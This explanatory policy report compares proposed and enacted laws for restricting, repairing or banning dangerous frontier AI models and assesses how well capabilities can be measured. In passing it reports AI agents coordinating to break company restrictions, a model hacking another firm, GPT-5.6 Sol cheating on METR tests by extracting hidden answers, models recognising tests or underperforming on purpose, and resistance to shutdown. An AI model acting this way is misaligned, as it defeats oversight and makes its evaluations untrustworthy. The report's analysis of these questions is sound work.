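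A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's operating records and its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model). The department would then use an inspection or forensic review to verify that the company had obeyed. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The company would have a chance to cure, as in Texas. A trivial violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days.

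The bill is much less clear about how a company can restore its model to full use. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) emphasises the graduated responses, which run from slowing a model down to turning it off and could include disabling one capability. But the bill sets no test that a repaired model has to pass, and no date on which an order expires. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to court. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee.

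### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, deals with repair in much more detail. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it, much as in California, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they are following it. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

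The auditor would check whether Larkfield had kept its promises, and the verifier would judge whether those promises were good enough. They would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is close to the "unreasonable risk" standard that the states gave up, except that an expert would apply it before any harm occurred.

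The verifier reports at least every six months and recommends corrective actions. Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is adequate. If Larkfield fails to reply or misrepresents the facts, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. An honest reply that the verifier finds inadequate seems to carry no penalty of its own, although the bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

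Verifiers would have a reason to recommend too many remedies. A verifier can lose its licence if it approves a model whose mitigation later proves inadequate, but not if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. A cautious verifier might therefore recommend every remedy it could think of, leaving officials to work out which ones mattered.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under that wording, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be some way off, so Heron might qualify on the day of its test.

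The Secretary would normally have to give Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which would last at most 45 days. Larkfield could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the imminent risk. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to 10 years in prison, but the bill would not make the capability itself a crime.

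The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a real change because, according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models over their hacking abilities.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, which make up most of the California and New York laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to this. Both federal bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them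 first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides what repair is enough? | What can an official order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The provider at first, then the Commission | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | The developer, in its own framework | No particular repair |
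| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Cost of computing and revenue, then an incident | Nobody, expressly | Suspension, shutdown or lesser limits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations, then size of developer | A licensed verifier advises; the Secretary decides in an emergency | Suspension or restriction |

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has already forced companies to destroy AI models, for reasons unrelated to what the models could do. It accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their pictures after they deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023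 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

In these cases, the FTC had to establish where the data came from and how the company had treated people, but it did not have to measure any capability. It could then require the company to delete the models trained on that data. Deletion was also practical, because each company controlled its own systems and had a business that could survive without them. The FTC could use the same remedy against a frontier model if its developer had obtained training data unlawfully, but a court would be more reluctant to order a company to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars. Heron's knowledge of biology could come entirely from lawfully obtained textbooks and papers, in which case this remedy would not apply.

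### What a developer can actually repair

Larkfield can make Heron safer without deleting it, but its options differ in how much of the danger they leave in the model. The quickest options don't change the model. Larkfield can screen questions and answers with a separate filter, limit dangerous subjects to customers whose identity it has checked, or withdraw Heron from the public. These measures work only while Heron runs on computers that Larkfield controls, and a filter can miss a request in an unfamiliar form.

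In refusal training, engineers show Heron many examples of dangerous requests followed by polite refusals. This mainly changes Heron's behaviour, and researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can undo the change.

Unlearning is more ambitious, since it tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it does in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. If the knowledge had been removed, retraining should not have helped with the facts it left out. Yet the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on those facts, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information. A regulator who tested Heron only by asking it questions after such a repair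 would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Safeguards last longer when developers remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the data and trained models on it from scratch. The models performed poorly on that subject and normally on others. The safeguard resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, far longer than earlier safeguards had lasted. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also small by frontier standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of what its developers had left out.

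Filtering also means repeating the most expensive part of development, so a regulator who demands it from Larkfield after Heron is finished is asking for a new model. It works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous pathogens, but a model learns to attack computers largely from the same material that teaches it to write and debug software. The incidents of summer 2026 involved attacks on computers, for which the realistic repairs are better isolation, closer monitoring and training that changes what the model tries to do.

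### Released weights

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. If Larkfield did this with Heron, it could no longer filter Heron's answers, suspend a user or stop anyone from training the refusals away. Nobody would have to install a safer version if Larkfield later produced one.

A recall does not solve this. A carmaker can write to the registered owners of a faulty car, but there is no register of who holds downloaded files, and anyone with a copy can make more. The Commission could make Larkfield take Heron off its website, but Article 93 is addressed to the provider, and copies on private computers would keep working.

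The FRONTIER Act goes further by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded Heron the week before and was working alone. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only published files for download.

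For a model with public weights, the assessment and repair have to come before release, and the repair has to withstand deliberate attempts to undo it. Larkfield's test of Heron with its refusals switched off better reflects what a downloader could do than a test of the finished product would, but it doesn't cover capabilities that people may later add through further training.

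## What would the bills to ban superintelligence make a crime?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would outlaw superintelligence, as well as any AI system that shows even one of six traits that the bill treats as steps towards it. Certain people who recklessly broke these bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also create a federal department with the power to order changes to a dangerous model. But a developer that found one of the six traits in its model would probably have broken the ban already, and the sponsors' summary contains no promise that repairing the model would protect anyone from prosecution.

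### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined superintelligence in two ways. They published a summary on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced the bill. The press release they issued the day they introduced it, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, has a narrower definition. Each definition has two parts, and a system that meets either part counts as superintelligence.

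| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could modify | Included, if the change is easy | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

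Suppose Heron, a model from the fictional developer Larkfield, writes software, translates, drafts contracts and reads X-rays about as well as professionals do, but is very bad at running months-long projects. Under the first description, Heron could already be superintelligence, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks. Under the second it is not, because it doesn't exceed them, and four occupations fall far short of most domains. Neither description specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field.

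The alternative test also became narrower because it no longer includes the word "undermining". That word could have covered a good deal of ordinary political manipulation, since a system that floods an election with convincing lies might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

A court would apply the bill's wording, not the press release. The release is shorter than a statute, so the bill may cover easily modified systems even though the release doesn't mention them. Some coverage, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, still relies on the earlier, broader description.

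### The precursor traits

As most people understand the word, superintelligence does not exist yet, so the traits that could lead to it would matter sooner. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill uses the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic" for any feature of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

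The sponsors' publicity suggests that the ban would cover two more dangerous abilities. The earlier release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" among those banned. On 23 September, Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

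Resistance to being switched off is a defect that a developer would be glad to remove. But the capacity to speed up AI research is mostly the capacity to write good code, run experiments and interpret the results, which customers pay for. Heron might fall under the bill because it programs well, whatever its score on the biology test.

If the six traits were only examples, the phrase "could lead to" could extend the ban to longer memory or cheaper computing, since either could lead to superintelligence. Reason describes the ban as applying to systems with one of the listed traits, which suggests the list is closed. The rule of lenity would also favour that reading.

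### The forbidden acts, and who could go to prison

The bills would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays a precursor trait. Reason reports that deployment would include internal use. This matters because a company could use a model to speed up its own research for months without selling it to anyone.

The ban on possession would cover people whom a repair duty has trouble reaching. If Larkfield published Heron's weights and Heron turned out to have a listed trait, everyone who kept a copy would possess a forbidden system. Those people would be as hard to find as they are under a recall, but the government could charge the ones it found. The ban on funding would cover investors, who rarely know what a model can do when they pay for it.

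The 20-year maximum seems to apply to fewer people than the ban does. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as covering "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. At Larkfield, a chief executive who approved Heron's training after her staff had warned her would be at risk. So would a hobbyist who built a forbidden system alone. An engineer who only followed instructions is neither a decision-maker nor unaffiliated, so he might escape the longest sentence. The sponsors' summary is broader and covers any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. The sponsors compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

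Recklessness would be enough, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at Larkfield wanted a dangerous model. The Texas act, by contrast, requires intent.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies normally get their charters from a state, but Reason refers to "federally chartered AI companies", so the bill apparently brings at least some developers under federal charters. According to Tom's Guide, companies could also lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

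Dissolving a company is hard to combine with requiring repair, because a dissolved company cannot retrain its model. If the government had seized Heron as an asset, the department's own staff would have to repair or destroy it.

### The pause on advanced AI

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Developers would then need authorisation to develop or distribute models that meet certain technical requirements, and separate approval before deploying them.

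The Sanders-Casar bill would pause only advanced AI development, according to its sponsors' summary, and Tom's Guide notes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces a widely read post that exaggerates the bill's scope by claiming it would pause all AI development in the United States (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

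Violations of the pause could be much easier to prove than violations of the bans. If the technical requirement is an amount of training compute, an inspector can check it against a company's records without anyone having to decide what the model can do.

The sponsors describe a pause with no fixed end date. It would last until officials set up a department and write its first rules, which could take years. Leaving the department unstaffed would prolong the pause, so a president who disliked the law could not shorten it that way.

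### Can a developer repair a precursor trait?

Suppose Larkfield's testers find that Heron can do most of an AI researcher's work unaided. Larkfield reports this to the department and offers to remove the ability. According to Reason's account of the ban, Larkfield has already violated it by developing a system that displays a listed trait and by still possessing that system.

Whether anyone at Larkfield has committed a crime depends on what they knew and when. If the ability surprised everyone, the decision-makers may not have been reckless when they approved the training. If they had trained Heron on records of AI experiments to make it a better researcher, they would have trouble claiming surprise. After the test result, they know what Heron is, so keeping it is at least reckless unless the law permits it.

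The department's powers suggest that something might. The sponsors' summary gives it one task for superintelligence and another for lesser dangers:

| System | Rule for developers | What the department would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Supervise its destruction |
| System with a dangerous capability, such as hacking or defying shutdown | Ban, if the capability is a listed trait | Supervise the capability's removal |
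| Other advanced AI | Pause, then federal approval | Inspect and approve, or refuse |

The department would have no reason to supervise the removal of a capability if Congress wanted every system with a precursor trait destroyed. Tom's Guide also reports that the department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. An order to modify Heron makes sense only if Heron still exists afterwards. A court would probably conclude that Larkfield may hold Heron while carrying out such an order, because otherwise Larkfield would commit a crime by obeying the government.

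That reading protects Larkfield only from the date of the order, so it doesn't cover the training or the days between the test and the order. The sponsors' summary mentions no grace period and no defence for a developer that reports a trait promptly. Their first release includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban and, a few lines later, has the agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Probably both apply at once, so the department would decide what to do with the model and prosecutors would decide whether to charge the people involved. A quick repair might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or a judge to pass a lighter sentence, but Larkfield could not insist on either. Tennessee's original bill also allowed both, since a court could order a developer to retrain a chatbot even though training it in the first place remained a felony.

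Congress could fix this with a short clause borrowed from Texas's cure period or from the British defence for internet companies that unknowingly store an image generator. A developer would commit no offence if it reported a precursor trait within, say, seven days of finding it and then obeyed the department. The clause would have to exclude developers that set out to create the trait, or they could build a forbidden system, use it for a week and then report it.

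Even with such a clause, someone would have to decide when a trait is gone. Reason describes the ban as covering systems that display a trait. Teaching Heron to refuse to help with AI research might pass that test, even though a user with the weights could undo the training. The 3 September definition of superintelligence was stricter, since it included systems that someone could easily modify. A strict test for the research trait would require Larkfield to make Heron worse at programming in general, and Larkfield might well prefer to delete Heron.

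### The British bill

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill similarly aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, but it is less likely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it.

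The British bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to defeat human authorities. A system that outperformed every doctor, lawyer and mathematician but could not overpower a government would not count, though its general ability would be enough under the American bill. The British definition is closer to what people fear about superintelligence, and it leaves more room for useful systems. It is also harder to test, because nobody can safely let a system try to defeat the authorities, and a smaller-scale test might not predict the result.

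The bill would require precursors to be monitored and restricted, which is closer to a repair duty than the American treatment of precursor traits. If Heron had a precursor, a regulator following this approach would start by monitoring Heron and limiting what Larkfield could do with it. Larkfield would not have broken the law merely by discovering the precursor.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that it was introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, was listed for Friday 13 November 2026, but a listing does not guarantee a debate. When the day's time runs out, a single MP can block the remaining bills by objecting. A bill that passes its second reading still has to go through several more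 stages in the Commons and then the House of Lords.

### The case for a ban

The sponsors begin their case with the incidents of summer 2026. In their first release, they say that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. MeriTalk adds that a Meta model hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access. The sponsors also mention the use of AI to create new viruses, which they regard as a step towards bioweapons.

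Sanders and Casar present the bill as holding companies to their own promises. Meta said last year that it would "stop development" if its technology went beyond its ability to operate safely, OpenAI said that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment. These promises support the pause more than the ban, because each company promised to stop until its safeguards caught up, not to give up building superintelligence forever.

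In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar calls superintelligence an "AI superweapon" that could ignore commands to turn off. He cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed one. The poll was conducted before the bill's text was public, so it measures support for the general idea, not for the bill's definition or penalties. Several AI company employees also endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

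In Britain, Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This is a problem for repair duties, which generally apply only after somebody finds a danger. If a system is capable enough to escape and resist correction, the first convincing evidence may come too late for repair. The argument is strong for superintelligence itself but weaker for a precursor such as skill at hacking, which testers can find in a model that people still control.

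The most common objection is that an American ban would hand the lead to China. Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, but it cannot make other countries sign them. Casar answers that nobody can win a race that ends at a cliff, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear non-proliferation during the Cold War. He also claims that Chinese models train on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow both countries. If he is right, the ban would gain some time, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from doing its own research.

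### Do today's models already have the traits?

Reason makes the most damaging objection to the bill's wording, arguing that, by the sponsors' own description, the leading companies already possess systems the bill would forbid. The sponsors said in their 23 September release that current AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", which is one of the traits listed in the bill, and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which closely matches another.

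The bill covers systems that automate "the process" of AI research and systems that "greatly accelerate" it. A defender of the bill could argue that a press release exaggerates and that the statutory wording is narrower, because automating the process might mean doing all of it, from choosing the question to training the next model. Under that reading, an assistant that writes code while people make the decisions would not automate the process, but it might well greatly accelerate it. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling meets the "greatly accelerate" test.

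The sponsors could also accept the objection and say the bill is meant to have this effect. Casar said on 23 September that the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and he did not describe this as a distant prospect. Someone who thinks current systems are already too dangerous has no reason to want a definition that exempts them.

That answer is consistent, but it changes what the bill does. Readers of the title would expect a ban on a future technology that would barely affect today's companies. If current models have the traits, the bill would make their developers stop using their best systems on the day it took effect, and the people in charge could face prison if they kept them. The department's repair powers would also become much more important, because the first systems it handled would be widely used products. A law with that effect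 needs to specify how long a company has to disable, repair or surrender a model that was legal when the company built it.

Reason also makes a broader complaint that the bill would punish systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less persuasive, because any ban on a dangerous capability does the same, and a law that applied only after the harm would be useless against the disasters the sponsors have in mind.

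### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November, Casar began promoting a smaller bill. Reason reports that he posted "Ban RSI" on X early that month. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes.

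When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to the larger bill. That bill gives little guidance because, according to Reason, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. One possible definition comes from Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which describes the process as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A company could avoid that definition by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of it. Another possible definition is the larger bill's first trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate research. This would cover that company's work, but it may also cover the coding assistants that developers already use.

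The skinny bill could also ban either the capacity for self-improvement or the activity. Banning the capacity would make Heron illegal even while it sat unused on a server. Larkfield could keep and sell Heron under a ban on the activity, but could not use it to run the research for its successor.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would combine a temporary ban with repair. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that it would ban AI that can improve itself and change its own objectives without human input, until the government has set up proper safeguards. Auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report to a new federal agency. The criminal penalties would apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A Larkfield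 manager who discovered a dangerous trait in Heron and kept the safeguards running would not risk prosecution for these offences by reporting it.

The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in November. Like the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. According to Common Dreams, the sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in the November midterms. President Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

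## Can dangerous capabilities be measured well enough to prove in court?

Some dangerous capabilities can be measured well enough to prove in court. If a model breaks into a company's computers, prosecutors can use the logs to show a jury that it had that ability. But testers can only estimate whether a model gives a novice "substantial help" or "greatly" accelerates research, and their estimates can vary several-fold depending on how they set up and score the test. An estimate near a legal threshold may well justify more safety work, but it will rarely be enough for a conviction.

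### How testers run a capability test

Testers first replace the dangerous capability with something they can safely measure, as the fictional Larkfield did with its harmless laboratory tasks. They then set the model up to perform as well as it can, run it on many tasks, score the results and compare the total score with a threshold.

During the test, the model runs inside a harness, software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and lets it use tools such as a code editor. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, the model has to decide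 which notes to carry forward, and Astra scored at most 62.7%. In the other, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Testers can easily miss a capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public version of the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had looked for the problem because the score was surprisingly low. A developer that could go to prison over a high score would have less reason to look.

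Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models fairly and the other to see what a model can do with the support its maker designed. A law about what someone can make a model do should probably use the higher score, but then a model could cross the legal line because an outsider had written a better harness. It is also easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

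### When the model cheats

The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

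| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a law banned models with a horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be legal under the first method and illegal under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

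Whether to fail a model that takes the answer from hidden files depends on what the law is trying to prevent. If the danger is automated research, counting the attempt as a failure makes sense, because the model has not shown that it can do the programming task. But finding a way into hidden files is part of the skill if the danger is hacking.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose. Repeating the test would not remove this error, because the model could do the same thing every time.

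### From a test score to real harm

Written tests suggest that models can answer many practical questions in biology. On the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22%. A high score does not show that a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The primary endpoint, set in advance, was completing the whole workflow. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

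Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. These results are too uncertain for a prosecutor to prove substantial help or for a developer to prove that its model was harmless. A regulator could also learn little from the trial about later models, though that would not matter in a prosecution over one of the models tested.

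Developers have sometimes treated a model as dangerous without establishing that it was. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These were sensible decisions, but a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a capability is poor evidence for a prosecutor, because the model may not have that capability. Such a statement could still trigger a repair duty.

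### Heron's score, with numbers

Suppose the regulation scores a model's help to novices from 0 to 100 and sets the legal limit at 50. Larkfield's model, Heron, scores 46 with a standard error of 6. If Larkfield repeated the test many times with new volunteers, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 6 points of the true value.

If errors follow the usual bell curve and there is no other information, the chance that Heron's true value is above 50 is about 25%. Other information could change that a lot. If similar models had true values centred on 40, with a standard deviation of 6, the chance would fall to about 5%. If their values were centred on 54, with the same spread, it would rise to 50%.

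A prosecutor might demand 95% confidence, meaning a score so high that a model exactly on the line would reach it only 5% of the time. That score is 50 + 1.645 × 6, or about 60. The stricter demand protects developers of legal models, but most models that are moderately over the line escape:

| Rule | Score that triggers it | Chance of catching a model truly at 55 | Chance of catching a model truly at 45 |
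|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban, at 95% confidence | about 60 | 21% | under 1% |
| Civil penalty for any score above the line | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Repair duty with a safety margin | 46 | 93% | 43% |

Under the repair duty, Larkfield would have to work on Heron even though Heron is probably legal. The duty would also apply to 43% of models with a true score of 45, which may be acceptable if the result is another month of tests but would be intolerable if the result were prison. A model with a true score of 55 scores below 46, and so avoids the duty, about 7% of the time. That chance rises to about 29% if the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score.

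A larger test would help. With four times as many volunteers, the standard error would fall to 3 and the score needed for 95% confidence would fall to about 55. A model truly at 55 would then score that high about half the time. But the standard error covers only chance differences between repeated tests, so adding volunteers would not reveal whether a poor harness had lowered the score. If a better harness would have added 5 points, Heron's score should have been 51, and the chance that Heron is over the line would be about 57%.

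Police in England and Wales allow for measurement error when they breath-test drivers. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police have generally not charged anyone who blows less than 40. A similar margin would be much wider for Heron, because the measurement is much less precise.

The 95% in this example is a statistical convention, and a conviction may be reversed on appeal if the judge puts a number on reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), Nevada's Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge placed reasonable doubt at about 7.5 on a scale of 10. Jurors would also weigh evidence besides the test, such as an email in which an engineer reported that Heron had walked her through a procedure she had never done before.

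### Has AI "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic?

The first trait banned by the Sanders and Casar bill is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Anthropic is the company with the best public evidence on this, and the estimates vary:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from figures in the private version | 1.97 times |
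| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's benchmark trend, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) |

The September figure comes from thezvi's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also reproduces METR's main conclusions. METR compared recent progress on benchmarks with the pace before October 2025, so a speed-up of 2 means a company makes two years' progress in one. METR interviewed about 15 staff and had access to data on unreleased models. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

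If "greatly" means a doubling, Anthropic's September statement does not prove it. METR's best estimate is right at that threshold, and its range extends well below it. If a 50% increase is enough, Anthropic's figure meets the test and METR's benchmark interval barely meets it, though METR's wider range still leaves some doubt.

These figures also don't isolate AI's contribution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Across METR's range, the same share gives 1.24 to 2.6 times.

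Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR had reasons to suspect an overestimate. The gains might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and Anthropic's earlier progress might have been better than the records suggest, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them are no more reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Technical workers in a separate survey by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value, perhaps because they knew of past research in which people overestimated such gains. METR (2026)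 also ran a trial with software developers, but found that its sample missed tasks on which people expected AI to help most, so the estimate was probably too low.

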